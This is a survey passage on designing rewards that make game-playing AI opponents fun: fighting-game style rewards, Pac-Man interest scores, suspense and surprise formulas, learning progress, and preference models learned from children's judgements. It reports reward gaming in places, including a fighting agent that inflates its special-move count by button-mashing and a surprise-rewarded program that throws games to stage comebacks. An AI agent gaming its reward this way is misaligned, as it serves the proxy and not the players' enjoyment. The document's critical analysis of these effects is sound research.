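The first part rewards the agent for taking more health than it loses. Other parts reward it for using special moves, keeping away from the opponent or close to it, being in the air, firing projectiles, and making a round longer or shorter. Penalties can discourage jumping or ordinary attacks. By changing the weights, the researchers produced agents that fight defensively, attack from the air or avoid combat. For beginners, they made agents that fight like newcomers or press the same buttons repeatedly.

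The game always responds in the same way to the same inputs, so an agent that trains only against its built-in fighters can memorise a fixed sequence of button presses. Agents trained only through self-play got stuck repeating a crouching or jumping kick. Wang and colleagues therefore used a mixture of opponents, 30% built-in fighters and 70% earlier versions of the agents.

The rewards changed how the agents fought. An agent with the researchers' new network and the ordinary reward for health made 64% more special moves than an agent from earlier research. Adding a reward for special moves raised the figure to 156%. Part of that increase came from the new network, so the added reward accounts for about 56% more special moves than the same network made with the ordinary reward. The defensive agent stood farther from its opponent than one with the ordinary reward and used projectiles slightly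 more often.

However, an agent that makes more special moves hasn't necessarily mastered them. The number of ordinary attacks also rose, though by less. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent presses roughly the right buttons over and over until a special move comes out. The reward counted special moves as a sign of skill, but the agent seems to have learned to produce them without much skill. A player facing it might see plenty of fireballs but would be unlikely to take it for an expert.

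In the system's second tier, a small version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 chooses which of these agents the player fights next. It reads a record of the player's wins, losses and behaviour, any comments the player typed after earlier fights, a description of the available agents, and some principles for choosing among them. If a player writes that the last opponent kept running away, the model can pick one that approaches, without anyone having to convert the complaint into a number.

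Six people tested the system, fighting five matches against opponents that the language model chose and five against opponents picked at random. The researchers added a delay of a minute or two before the random matches, because the model took about that long to choose. On average, the testers rated the model's choices higher for enjoyment and suitable difficulty, and they preferred those matches overall. They rated the variety of opponents about the same in both sets.

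Wang and colleagues did not run significance tests because the sample was so small. Even if five of the six participants had preferred the model's choices, a split at least that lopsided in either direction would happen 22% of the time by chance. A bigger study of the same design still couldn't show whether the style rewards made any opponent more fun to fight, because all the opponents came from the same collection. It could only compare ways of choosing between them. The model may have helped mainly by sparing beginners the strongest agents, which would be a form of difficulty adjustment.

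### Letting a designer judge the style

Wang and colleagues had to define a word like "defensive" in terms of distances and projectiles. Microsoft's researchers found the limits of this approach when they rewarded an agent for keeping away from walls and it stood in the most open spot. A designer watching the agent would see at once that this was wrong.

Their designer-centred approach uses that ability. The designer compares examples of the agent's behaviour and picks the one closer to the style they have in mind, without having to specify how many centimetres from a wall looks natural. From these choices, the computer learns a reward model, a function that predicts which behaviour the designer would prefer, and the agent then trains on its predictions.

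This is a sensible way to get a style that somebody can recognise but not define, which may be exactly what a studio wants. But the reward model learns the designer's taste. A designer watching a fighter might prefer it to move gracefully, while the person fighting it mostly notices that they can never land a punch. A program could take account of this by learning from players' comparisons instead, but players can make them only after they have played.

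## Formulas for fun computed from the course of play

A program can easily record every move of a game, so a designer may hope to calculate how much fun the player had without asking. Roberts and colleagues argued for this approach in general terms in 2009. The usual reward of +1 or −1 treats a long series of moves as a single event, but players also care how they got to the end, and a hard-fought loss can be more enjoyable than an easy win. Roberts and colleagues therefore want game AI to evaluate the whole trajectory. They compare a trajectory to a story because both are series of events that change the situation.

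On this view, a program can have a good reason to make a bad move. Roberts and colleagues give an example from a chess opening, the Falkbeer Counter-Gambit. White moves a knight to the centre of the board, where it looks strong, but Black has exactly one reply, a pawn move, that wins the knight. A program playing White could make the knight move on purpose, to give its opponent a chance to find that reply. A program playing Black could see the pawn move and choose something else. Roberts and colleagues call these "intelligent mistakes", a term from a 2008 magazine article. The idea works only if the player believes the program is playing to win.

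In poker, they would let the program deal the cards as well, so that it could give a player the right card at the right moment. They admit that too many coincidences would reveal that the program was choosing the cards.

### Matching a mixture of games

Their method for choosing such moves is called a targeted trajectory distribution Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts, sees what happens and acts again. The designer specifies how often each kind of complete game should occur, for example by supplying a set of good games to imitate. The program then chooses its moves at random, with probabilities that reproduce those frequencies as closely as possible.

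Let $\tau$ be the game so far, $\tau'$ a way it could stand one step later, and $P^*$ the share of the target games that begin in a given way. The program looks for move probabilities $\pi$ such that, for every $\tau'$,

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid \tau)\,P(\tau' \mid \tau, a) = \frac{P^*(\tau')}{P^*(\tau)}$$

The left side is the chance that the game will continue as $\tau'$. The right side is how often it should.

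In draughts, a designer might want the child to fall behind and then win in 50% of games, to fall behind and lose narrowly in 30%, and to lead throughout in 20%. The child should then come back to win in 50 of every 80 games in which they fall behind, or 62.5%. If the child takes four out of five chances to come back, the program should offer one with probability 0.625/0.8, or about 0.78. A child who takes only half the chances will come back at most 50% of the time, even if the program always offers one, so the program can't reach the 62.5% target.

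An agent that matches frequencies gains nothing by producing more comebacks than the designer asked for. An agent that maximises a reward for good stories would instead look for the highest-scoring story and steer every game towards it, and the child would soon be able to predict how each game would go.

The designer still has to decide which games belong in the target. Roberts and colleagues list some measures from research on interactive drama, such as whether consecutive events happen in the same place and whether the subplots eventually give way to a single one. For chess, they suggest looking for forks and pins. They assume, without having tested it on players, that a game with a good dramatic shape is fun to play. A fork may also please the player who finds it much more than the one who walks into it, and a count of forks doesn't capture this important difference.

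### An interest score for Pac-Man's ghosts

In *Towards Optimizing Entertainment in Computer Games*, Yannakakis and Hallam (2007) proposed a formula for fun in one kind of game and checked it against people's judgements. They used a simplified version of *Pac-Man*, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while four ghosts chase him. Pac-Man moves twice as fast as the ghosts, so they have to cooperate to catch a good player. From watching games of this type, Yannakakis and Hallam concluded that ghosts are interesting if they are neither too easy nor too hard to escape, behave differently from one game to the next, and keep moving all over the maze.

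The formula has a term for each of these. It uses a series of games in which the ghosts take $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_N$ steps to catch the player.

- The challenge term is $T = \sqrt{1 - \bar{t}/t_{\text{longest}}}$, where $\bar{t}$ is the average time and $t_{\text{longest}}$ the longest. It is 0 if the player always survives for the same time.
- The variety term is $S = \sigma/\sigma_{\max}$, the standard deviation of the times divided by the largest it could be if every game lasted between 35 and 320 steps.
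- The spatial term, $H$, measures how evenly the ghosts spread out. If they make $v_i$ visits to cell $i$ of the maze and $V$ visits in all, then for one game

$$H = \left[-\frac{1}{\log V}\sum_i \frac{v_i}{V}\log\frac{v_i}{V}\right]^4$$

The part in brackets is a normalised entropy. It is 0 if the ghosts stay in one cell and rises as they visit more cells more equally. Raising it to the fourth power makes the formula favour ghosts that cover the maze very thoroughly. After averaging $H$ over the games, the interest score is

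$$I = \frac{T + 2S + 3H}{6}$$

The table gives the score for three invented groups of ghosts, each over four games and all with the same spatial term.

| Ghosts | Steps to catch the player | $T$ | $S$ | $H$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 50, 100, 150, 300 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Regular | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Alternating | 35, 320, 35, 320 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

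The formula rightly scores the varied ghosts above the regular ones. But it gives the highest score to the alternating ghosts, which catch the player almost at once in half the games and pose little threat in the rest. The erratic draughts program got a high $R_{\text{even}}$ in much the same way. The challenge term $T$ alone can also be high for bad games. If the ghosts caught the player in 35 steps in 99 games out of 100 and in 320 steps in the other, $T$ would be 0.94. Yannakakis and Hallam recognise that very short games tend to be frustrating, but say that such games were not frequent in their experiments.

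They also set the weights 1, 2 and 3 by judgement, so that ghosts that move at random would score lowest, near-optimal hunters higher, and ghosts that simply follow the player highest. Against three computer-controlled players, the followers scored about 0.77 and the near-optimal hunters between 0.69 and 0.75. This was expected, because the ranking was built into the formula. Only tests with people could show whether the ranking was right.

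Yannakakis and Hallam tested the formula with thirty people, aged 17 to 51, using five groups of ghosts with interest scores from 0.18 to 0.80. Each person played sets of five games against three of the groups and, after each pair of sets, said which set was more interesting. Their answers matched the formula's ranking in 125 of 180 comparisons, or 69%, where guessing would match about half the time.

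The scores matched people's choices best when the difference between them was large. When two groups of ghosts scored 0.32 and 0.80, people chose the higher-scoring group 16 times out of 18. When the groups scored 0.49 and 0.65, people chose the lower-scoring group 13 times out of 18. The formula evidently distinguishes some dull ghosts from some interesting ones, but a program using it to improve ghosts that are already fairly good could easily make them worse.

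The formula also worked better for some people than for others. Twelve of the thirty mostly agreed with it and explained their choices by what the ghosts did. Six tended to prefer games in which they had scored well. The remaining twelve mentioned various things, including the controls, graphics, difficulty and length of the game. The formula assumes that a player's interest comes mainly from how the opponents behave, so it leaves out most of what the other eighteen cared about.

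Yannakakis and Hallam wanted the ghosts to become more interesting during play, but they didn't use the interest score as the ghosts' reward. Instead, their program measured every 50 steps how well each ghost had closed in on the player. It could then make a slightly altered copy of the best ghost, and the copy replaced the worst ghost if it did better in a short test. The less evenly the ghosts covered the maze, the more often the program made copies and the more it altered them. Against computer-controlled players, this raised the interest score above 0.7 in eight of nine attempts, but it usually took thousands of games.

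Each person played only 50 games against the learning ghosts. Afterwards, these ghosts had an average computed score of 0.700, compared with 0.694 for the original ones. The players' preferences matched the computed scores in 35 of 60 comparisons, which could easily be chance.

### Suspense and surprise

The interest score doesn't depend on the order of the player's games, and it ignores how the danger rises and falls within a game. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) proposes formulas that do depend on how events unfold. The three economists wanted to explain why people enjoy following a tennis match or a mystery novel when they can't do anything with the information. In their account, a moment is suspenseful if the audience's beliefs about the outcome may be about to change a lot, and surprising if those beliefs have just changed a lot.

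For a game that the player either wins or loses, let $p_t$ be the player's chance of winning after step $t$, as the player sees it. Apart from a constant factor of $\sqrt{2}$, the basic definitions are

$$\text{suspense}_t = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_t\left[(p_{t+1} - p_t)^2\right]} \qquad \text{surprise}_t = |p_t - p_{t-1}|$$

Suspense is the standard deviation of the next belief, so it depends on everything that might happen next, whereas surprise depends only on what did happen.

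Two moments in a draughts game show the difference between suspense and surprise. Early on, the child's chance of winning is 0.6. The child is equally likely to spot a double capture, which raises the chance to 0.9, or miss it, which lowers it to 0.3. The suspense is 0.3, and so is the surprise, whichever happens. Near the end, the child's chance is 0.9, and the child will either avoid one last trap and win or fall into it and lose. The suspense is again 0.3, but the surprise will be 0.1 if the child avoids the trap and 0.9 if not.

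To calculate surprise, a program needs an estimate of $p$ after every move. Ely and colleagues estimated it for tennis by assuming that the server had a fixed chance of winning each point, 0.64 in the 2011 US Open. For suspense, they also calculated what the estimate would have been if each point had gone the other way. In a board game, the program would need the probability that the player chooses each reply. A model like Maia, which predicts human moves, could supply these.

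Adding up the surprise over a game gives a possible reward. Here it is for three games of four steps each.

| Game | Player's chance of winning | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 1 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7 |
| One-sided | 0.5, 0.9, 0.95, 0.98, 1 | 0.4 + 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.5 |
| Staged | 0.5, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.9 |

The close game scores slightly higher than the one-sided game, as it should. A total of 0.5 is the lowest possible for any game that starts even and ends in a win or a loss. In the staged game, the program throws away its position, recovers it, throws it away again and then wins. A program much stronger than its opponent could do this in every game and score about four times as much as in the close game.

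The player might be thrilled the first time, but Ely and colleagues define surprise by what the audience believes, and assume that the audience is rational. A rational player who puts their chance of winning at 0.9 must win nine times out of ten. In the staged game the player always loses, so someone who had worked out the pattern would put their chance at 0 from the first move and feel no surprise. An estimate of 0.9 would be correct only if the program kept playing to win.

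This provides a check on the program. A rational player's belief can't drift in a predictable direction, because the player would already have taken the drift into account. So in games that start at 0.5 and end in a win or a loss, the squared changes in $p$ must add up to 0.25 per game on average over a long series, though a single game may exceed that. The squared changes in the staged game add up to 2.25, nine times that average. By the same reasoning, the total surprise over four steps can't average more than 1. If a program's games average 2.9, its estimates of $p$ no longer describe the games it is playing.

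Ely and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with an imaginary novelist, Mrs. X, who writes murder mysteries. She would like to end every book with a twist, but readers who expect one will stop believing the early clues. To keep her twists surprising, she has to publish some books in which the obvious suspect did it. They observe that the problem is smaller in sport, because a team with a big lead wants to win and won't slack off to make the match exciting. An AI opponent rewarded for surprise, however, does have a reason to slack off when it is ahead.

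A reward for suspense would lead to a different kind of game than a reward for surprise. For each, Ely and colleagues calculated the best way to reveal an outcome to a rational audience over a fixed number of steps. For suspense, the audience's beliefs should usually move a little towards one result, with occasional reversals that become rarer but larger as the end approaches, and the outcome should stay in doubt until the last step. For surprise, some games have to be decided early, because the audience must sometimes be right when it thinks it knows the result.

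There is some evidence that the definitions capture part of what people feel. Li, Bramley and Gureckis (2021), in *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense*, built a task based on blackjack that could produce different patterns of suspense, and found that the definition of suspense helped explain people's responses. Buraimo, Forrest and colleagues (2020), in *Unscripted Drama*, examined television audiences across nearly 50,000 minutes of English Premier League football. Suspense and surprise partly explained how many people were watching, as did what they call shock, the gap between the current chances of each result and the chances before the match.

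But football viewers are not playing, and they know both teams are trying to win. Neither study tested an opponent that creates suspense on purpose.

These formulas assume that people enjoy learning how a game will turn out. They leave out any satisfaction in playing well, and they treat good and bad news alike, so a player almost certain to win can have as much suspense as one almost certain to lose. Roberts and colleagues use an older definition from the study of drama, in which suspense is the anxiety of thinking that one probably can't avoid a bad outcome. By that definition, only the losing player feels suspense. Ely and colleagues note that the stakes also matter, since someone with nothing at stake feels little suspense, and someone awaiting the result of surgery is in no mood for entertainment.

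### Fun as learning

A coin toss has as much suspense as a single step can have, but players can't get better at it. In Raph Koster's theory, a game is fun while the player is learning its patterns. It gets boring once the player has mastered them, and it isn't fun if the player can't make them out.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has a more mathematical version, which researchers have used to make robots and programs explore. As *Leveling up fun* summarises it, the agent keeps a model that predicts what will happen, and its fun is the amount by which the model improves. If $e_t$ is the model's prediction error after step $t$, measured on the same kind of situation each time, the reward is

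$$r_t = e_{t-1} - e_t$$

Learning progress is a reward based on how much an agent's predictions improve. It separates what the agent can learn from what is merely unpredictable. A string of random numbers keeps surprising the agent, but its predictions never improve, so the reward is 0. The reward is also 0 for a string of identical numbers once the agent has seen a few.

A child learning to spot double captures might miss 60% of them at first, then 40%, 25%, 20% and 20% again. The learning progress is 0.2, 0.15, 0.05 and 0, so the program should now set up something new. On this theory the program has to keep finding things the child can't do yet but soon will, and keeping the game close isn't enough.

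If setbacks count as negative progress, the rewards add up to the first error minus the last, as with potential-based shaping, so the program gains nothing by confusing the child and then clearing up the confusion. If the reward counted only improvements, on the grounds that learning is fun and forgetting is neutral, the program could earn reward repeatedly by teaching the child a habit, breaking it and teaching it again.

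Schmidhuber's agent can measure its own prediction error, but a draughts program can't measure the child's and has to infer what the child has learned from the child's moves. This is difficult in practice because a child who passes up a capture may not have seen it, or may have had a better idea.

### Mario levels that vary the right amount

The level generators in *The Fun Facets of Mario* avoid this difficulty by measuring variety instead of learning. The reward is highest for a moderate amount of change, on the reasoning that a player has nothing to learn from a new stretch of level very like the last one, and may find a completely different one too hard to make sense of.

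The agent builds a *Super Mario Bros* level from segments 28 tiles wide, adding one at a time. It takes the last four segments as input and outputs 20 numbers. A neural network trained on existing levels turns these numbers into the next segment. A simulated player then runs through the finished level, and the agent receives its rewards.

To reward a segment, the computer compares it with each of the four before it. If $D_k$ is the difference from the segment $k$ places back and $g$ is the target difference, the comparison scores

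$$a_k = \min\left\{r_k,\; 1 - \frac{|D_k - g|}{g}\right\}, \qquad r_k = 1 - \frac{k}{5}$$

and the segment's reward is $(a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4)/(r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + r_4)$, which can't exceed 1. The cap $r_k$ makes the formula more tolerant of differences from older segments, because players gradually forget them.

The agent receives this reward for two kinds of difference. The first is in how often each two-by-two pattern of tiles appears, with a target of 0.1. The second is in the routes the simulated player takes, with a target of 0.25. The agent also receives a penalty of 1 for a segment the simulated player can't get through.

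A segment gets the highest score, 0.8, if its tile patterns differ from the previous segment's by 0.08 to 0.12. An exact copy gets 0, and a difference of 0.3 gets −1. A difference of 0.02 to 0.18 from the segment four back gets the full 0.2.

Each generator trained on a million segments, and the researchers then averaged its results over 100 new levels.

| Generator's reward, besides playability | Tile variety score | Route variety score | Unplayable segments |
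|---|---|---|---|
| Route variety | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.5% |
| Tile variety | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.0% |
| Both | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.1% |
| None (random choices) | 0.49 | 0.54 | 17.2% |

The generators learned to maximise their rewards. The one trained on routes alone made levels that look monotonous, even though the simulated player moved through them in different ways.

The researchers assumed that the levels Nintendo's designers made are fun, without having people rate them, and compared 729 stretches of those levels with 1,000 randomly generated levels. Most of the human-designed levels scored high on both kinds of variety, while the random levels' scores were scattered. But the researchers had tried several target values on these same levels and kept the ones that separated good from bad most clearly, so that choice accounts for some of the difference in scores. They acknowledge that players don't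 enjoy every human-designed level and that the formulas still need testing on people.

The results with different simulated players give a reason to doubt the formula. The researchers used a "runner" that finishes as fast as it can, a "killer" that goes after enemies and a "collector" that goes after coins. The generator trained with the killer seemed to produce fewer enemies, and the one trained with the collector fewer coins. Lots of enemies would make the killer's route vary greatly from one segment to the next, and the formula penalises too much variation. If the killer stands for a person who likes fighting enemies, the generator learned to give that person less of what they enjoy.

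A generator trained with the runner also made levels that suited only the runner. The killer failed to complete 68% of the segments. Koster's theory is about what a particular person can learn, but these rewards measure the player's skill only by whether the simulated player reaches the end, and they don't measure whether anybody learns.

### Whether people enjoy learning progress

In *Leveling up fun*, Brändle, Wu and Schulz tested the learning theory on people. Votes from three commercial games showed that players preferred intermediate difficulty. This is only indirect evidence for the theory, because nobody measured how much the players had learned, and several other theories of motivation predict the same preference.

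The measures also varied in quality. In the puzzle game *Robozzle*, players rated difficulty themselves and may have called a level "intermediate" because they enjoyed it. For the racing game *Trackmania*, the researchers counted each track's awards without dividing by the number of people who drove it, so popular difficulty categories may look more enjoyable than they are.

The data from *Super Mario Maker*, in which people build and share levels, are better. They cover about 33 million attempts at 115,032 levels. Brändle and colleagues measured difficulty as the share of players who never finished a level, and enjoyment as the share who gave it a star. Players liked levels of intermediate difficulty, but they also liked very easy levels and preferred them to slightly harder ones. Learning progress doesn't explain that, since players have little to learn from a level that almost everyone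 can finish.

Two experiments examined learning more directly. In one, 98 people guessed which number a virtual machine would produce next. Each machine drew its numbers from a bell curve, and the curves ranged from very narrow to very wide. After three guesses, people could switch to a new machine whenever they liked. Their pay didn't depend on their guesses, and they could collect it without playing.

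A simulated learner kept making progress longest on curves of medium width. It found the answer almost at once on a narrow curve and never learned much on a very wide one. People showed the same pattern, but their peak was at a different width. They stayed longest with a variance of 1, which counted as narrow in the main simulation, where the peak was at 10 or 100. Brändle and colleagues point out that the peak moves if the learner starts with different expectations. That may well be right, but then the theory predicts only that a peak exists, and a designer needs to know where it is.

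In the other experiment, 44 people uncovered numbers on a grid. Some grids were smoother than others, meaning that neighbouring tiles had more similar numbers and were easier to predict. The simulated learner made progress longest on moderately smooth grids. People uncovered the most tiles on somewhat smoother ones, and only the smoothest setting provided evidence that their interest declined beyond that point. They also uncovered more tiles when the numbers were higher, even though the points were worth nothing.

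That last result fits the popularity of the easy Mario levels. People seem to like success even when it teaches them nothing, and a reward based only on learning progress would not account for that. In the guessing game, as in the level ratings, people preferred a difficulty close to what they had expected. This is evidence against a related theory, that fun is greatest when people learn faster than expected, because people should then prefer levels that turn out easier than they look.

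The researchers counted people's guesses and the tiles they opened, but didn't ask in either experiment whether people were having fun. Someone may keep going because a task is absorbing or because they want to finish what they started. The experiments measured learning, but the only data on liking came from the votes, which didn't measure learning, so the study doesn't directly show that people enjoy themselves more when they learn more.

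## Learning what is fun from players' own judgements

A designer who has no theory of fun can still ask players which games they enjoyed and train a reward model on their answers. The program that plays the game, or sets it up, then tries to maximise the enjoyment that the model predicts. Microsoft's researchers used the same procedure to learn a designer's idea of good style rather than players' idea of fun.

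The program needs a model of players' judgements because people can't rate enough games themselves. Self-play may take a hundred thousand games, and a child might be willing to answer questions after only four. A model trained on a few hundred answers can score every game, including kinds that no player has judged. Its scores for those kinds can be wrong, and a program that optimises hard for a high score tends to find games that the model overrates.

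### Ratings and comparisons

Players use rating scales differently, which makes it hard to compare their answers to the obvious question of how much fun a game was from 1 to 5. If a child who gives everything a 5 plays against program A, and a child who never gives a 5 plays against program B, A will look like the better opponent.

Asking for a pairwise preference avoids this problem. Each child plays against both programs and says which game was more fun, so it doesn't matter how generously the child gives marks. In *Real-time Game Adaptation for Optimizing Player Satisfaction*, Yannakakis and Hallam favour such questions because they assume less about what a child means by "fun" and make different children's answers comparable. The researchers had set the weights of their Pac-Man formula by hand, and report that networks later trained on players' choices did better than a hand-written formula.

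Comparisons have their own drawbacks. The child has to play two games for each one and remember the first while judging the second. The answer also doesn't show how strong the preference is. And the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of games. A set of 121 games makes 7,260 pairs, and although a researcher wouldn't need to test them all, ratings are more practical for a set that large. If enough randomly chosen people rate each game, the effects of generous and harsh raters roughly cancel out.

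### Turning choices into scores

A reward has to be a number, so the program must convert players' choices between two options into scores. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that odds multiply. If players prefer A to B by odds of 3 to 1, and B to C by 2 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 6 to 1.

Let $O(A,B)$ be the odds that a player prefers A to B. Pick any game $R$ as a reference and define the score of A as $u_A = \ln O(A,R)$. Because odds multiply, $O(A,B) = O(A,R)/O(B,R)$, and so

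$$\ln O(A,B) = u_A - u_B$$

The odds of an event with probability $P$ are $P/(1-P)$. Solving for the probability gives

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

This is the Elo formula in different units, with 400 Elo points equal to a difference of about 2.3 in $u$. The scores here come from which of two games players found more fun, rather than which of two players won.

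Suppose children compare three draughts programs in pairs. Of 20 children, 15 prefer a steady program to a gentle one that gives pieces away, so the odds are 3 to 1. Of another 18, 12 prefer the gentle program to a ruthless one, so the odds are 2 to 1. If the ruthless program's score is set to 0, the gentle one scores $\ln 2 = 0.69$ and the steady one scores $0.69 + \ln 3 = 1.79$. The model then predicts that a child will prefer the steady program to the ruthless one with probability 0.86, although no child has compared them. If 21 more children try both, about 18 should choose the steady one. If only 11 do, no set of scores can fit all three results well. This could happen because the groups had different tastes, or because the children judged each pair on different grounds.

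These scores cover only the three programs. To judge new games, the designer replaces the list of scores with a function $u_\theta(x)$ of measurements $x$, such as the length of the game or how often the lead changed hands. Training looks for the settings $\theta$ that make the players' actual choices most probable:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(u_\theta(x_i^{+}) - u_\theta(x_i^{-})\right)}}$$

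where $x_i^{+}$ describes the game that the player chose in comparison $i$ and $x_i^{-}$ the one they rejected.

In the simplest model, $u$ is a weight $w$ times the number of lead changes. In this example, $w$ starts at 0.1 and a child prefers a game with five lead changes to a game with one. The games score 0.5 and 0.1, so the model gives this choice a probability of 0.60. The slope of the logarithm of that probability with respect to $w$ is $(1 - 0.60) \times (5 - 1) = 1.6$. If each training step moves $w$ by a tenth of the slope, $w$ rises to 0.26 and the probability rises to 0.74. Other children's answers will then raise or lower $w$ in the same way.

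The scores are only meaningful relative to one another. Adding 10 to all of them changes no prediction, so the model can't distinguish the best of three enjoyable games from the best of three dull ones. Pooling the answers can also hide disagreement. If half of the children always prefer the steady program and half always prefer the gentle one, the two programs get equal scores, as they would if no child had a preference. A program optimising those scores would pick either, even though the choice matters to every child. One remedy is to include measurements of the player in $x$, so that the model can score the same game differently for different children.

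### Stamping on bugs

Yannakakis and Hallam did this with Playware, a playground made of electronic floor tiles, each with a light and a pressure sensor. In their game, Bug-Smasher, coloured lights called bugs appear one after another on a grid of 36 tiles, and the child stamps on each bug before it disappears. The researchers made nine versions of the game by combining three speeds at which the bugs appeared with three levels of spread over the tiles. They measured the spread by its entropy, $H$, and called it "curiosity" because a wider spread makes it harder for the child to guess where the next bug will appear.

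Seventy-two children aged 8 to 10 played pairs of versions for 90 seconds each and chose the one that was more fun. Equipment failures eliminated 7 of the 144 comparisons, leaving 137. The tiles also recorded how each child played, which gave the researchers nine measurements, including the child's score, response times and how hard the child stamped.

A search procedure added measurements to the model one at a time, always choosing the one that improved prediction most. The four it selected were $H$, the child's average response time, the variation in the pressure of the child's steps, and the number of steps. A small neural network turned these into a predicted fun score, $y$, between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the network with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined the networks whose scores agreed best with the children's choices. As in Bradley–Terry, the aim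 was to give the preferred game the higher score.

Yannakakis and Hallam trained networks on two thirds of the comparisons and tested them on the rest, repeating this three times. The networks correctly predicted 70%, 73% and 90% of the choices, an average of 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. This average is probably slightly too high, because the same tests had guided the choice of measurements. In further experiments, networks that used the same four measurements averaged 82%.

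The model also showed that children who responded quickly tended to enjoy a medium or wide spread of bugs, while slower children preferred the bugs to stay in a few places. The Pac-Man formula could not have produced different recommendations for the two groups, because its only information about the player was how long they survived.

### Adapting the game to the child

The networks had been trained to rate finished games, but improving a game in progress requires an estimate before it ends. Yannakakis and Hallam therefore assumed that a child's judgement of the whole 90 seconds applied equally to each part. They tested the three networks on shorter stretches of the recorded games, and average accuracy fell to 62% for halves and to about 58% for the shortest pieces. Overlapping 45-second stretches, starting every 15 seconds, gave slightly better accuracy, at 65%, and let the program adjust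 the game at 45, 60 and 75 seconds.

The researchers used the network that had scored 90%. At each of the three moments, the program calculated how $y$ would change if the bugs spread out slightly more, and changed the spread as follows:

$$H \rightarrow \begin{cases} \text{one level up} & \text{if } \partial y/\partial H > 0.1 \\ \text{one level down} & \text{if } \partial y/\partial H < -0.1 \\ \text{one level up or down, at random} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

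Speed was not an input to the network, so the program controlled it indirectly. The bugs sped up if $y$ would rise with more steps and quicker responses, and slowed down if it would rise with fewer steps and slower responses.

Twenty-four children who had never seen the game each played two adaptive games and two static ones, in which the bugs' speed and spread stayed at average values. After every game but the first, the child compared it with the one before. The form also offered "equally fun" and "neither was fun", so a child without a preference didn't have to invent one.

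In the 50 comparisons between an adaptive and a static game, children preferred the adaptive game 18 times and the static one 12 times. In the other 20 they found the games equally fun, and nobody said that neither was fun. Yannakakis and Hallam accept that the preference isn't statistically significant, and give a probability of 0.10 that it arose by chance. But 0.10 is the probability of at least 19 of the 30 choices favouring the adaptive game by chance, and the probability for at least 18, the number observed, is 0.18. They also note that the adaptive game was at least as much fun as the static one in 76% of comparisons, but by the same count the static game was at least as much fun in 64%.

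The network's own score improved much more clearly. The adaptive game scored higher in 28 of the 37 pairs in which the two games' scores differed by at least 0.05. It tended to score higher whether or not the child had preferred it. The program raised the reward, but the children's answers give only weak evidence that it made the game more fun.

The score did, however, carry some information about the children's enjoyment. During the adaptive game, the score dropped after at least one adjustment in 10 of the 12 cases in which the child preferred the static game, but in only 6 of the 18 cases in which the child preferred the adaptive game. Some of the failures may therefore come from how the program used the model. A slope shows which way to change the spread but not how far, and changing it by a whole level may have been too much. With so little time left, the program could seldom recover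 from a bad adjustment.

### What an answer after the game leaves out

Yannakakis and Hallam themselves call it a "rather dubious assumption" that a preference stated at the end holds for the whole game. A child may enjoy the first minute, get tired and report only the tiredness. Asking during play would locate the good and bad moments more precisely, but the interruption would change the child's experience of the game.

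The answers also have to be consistent with one another for a set of scores to describe them. The researchers checked whether the order of the two games affected the children's choices and found no strong sign that it did. They did not establish that a child who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, which must hold on average for the Bradley–Terry model to fit. Because people may answer to please whoever is asking, the children filled in a form instead of speaking to an interviewer.

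Sensors can monitor players without asking them anything. Sweating, for example, changes the skin's electrical conductance, which indicates arousal (how excited or tense a person is). Yannakakis and Hallam mention this possibility but warn that it requires the new assumption that one can infer fun from arousal.

Yannakakis later worked with Matthew Barthet and Antonios Liapis on agents whose reward depends on arousal. Their *Go-Blend Behavior and Affect* (2021) trained agents on an arcade game with a reward of roughly this form:

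$$R = (1-\lambda)\,R_{\text{play}} + \lambda\,R_{\text{arousal}}$$

The first part rewards playing well. The second rewards the agent for matching the pattern of arousal that human players had reported. The agent's own "arousal" is estimated from what people felt in similar situations. Depending on the value of $\lambda$, agents mostly played for points, mostly followed the human pattern, or mixed the two.

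These agents imitate a player's arousal and don't try to excite a human opponent. A designer could use the same predictions to reward an AI opponent, but that would reward arousal, which isn't the same as enjoyment. Psychologists often describe an emotion by its arousal and, separately, by its valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant it is. A child about to make a double capture has high arousal, and so does a child whose older brother is laughing at their blunder. A reward based on arousal alone wouldn't favour the capture, and it would be low for a quiet game that an adult and child both enjoyed.

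### Games that nobody has played yet

People also judge games before playing them, when they decide whether to play. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict these judgements from the rules. They made 121 two-player games related to noughts and crosses. One uses a 7×7 board and requires four in a row to win, but the first player can win only on a diagonal. In another, the player who makes three in a row loses.

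The researchers asked 246 people to rate how fun the games were, from 0 for the least fun game of this kind to 100 for the most. Each person rated ten of the games plus ordinary noughts and crosses. They had to think about each game for at least a minute, and could try out moves on an empty board. This gave about 20 ratings per game, and the researchers removed the 10% that were farthest from the other people's average. They analysed fun for 118 of the games, leaving out three with infinite boards.

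To predict the ratings, Collins and colleagues built an artificial beginner, which they call the Intuitive Gamer, and simulated games between copies of it. It considers each possible move but doesn't look any further ahead. The value of a move is

$$V = 2^{n_1} + 2^{n_2} + 2^{1-\xi}$$

Here $n_1$ is the length of the longest line the move would give the player, counting only lines that could still win, plus 1 if the move wins the game. In the second term, which rewards defence, $n_2$ is the length of the line the opponent could have made on that square, minus 0.5 unless the move blocks a win. The last term favours the middle of the board, since $\xi$ runs from 0 at the centre to 1 in the corners. The beginner then picks a move at random, with probability proportional to $e^V$. Suppose four in a line wins, and the beginner can either make its own line of three or stop the opponent from making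 one, on squares equally near the centre. It makes its own about eight times as often.

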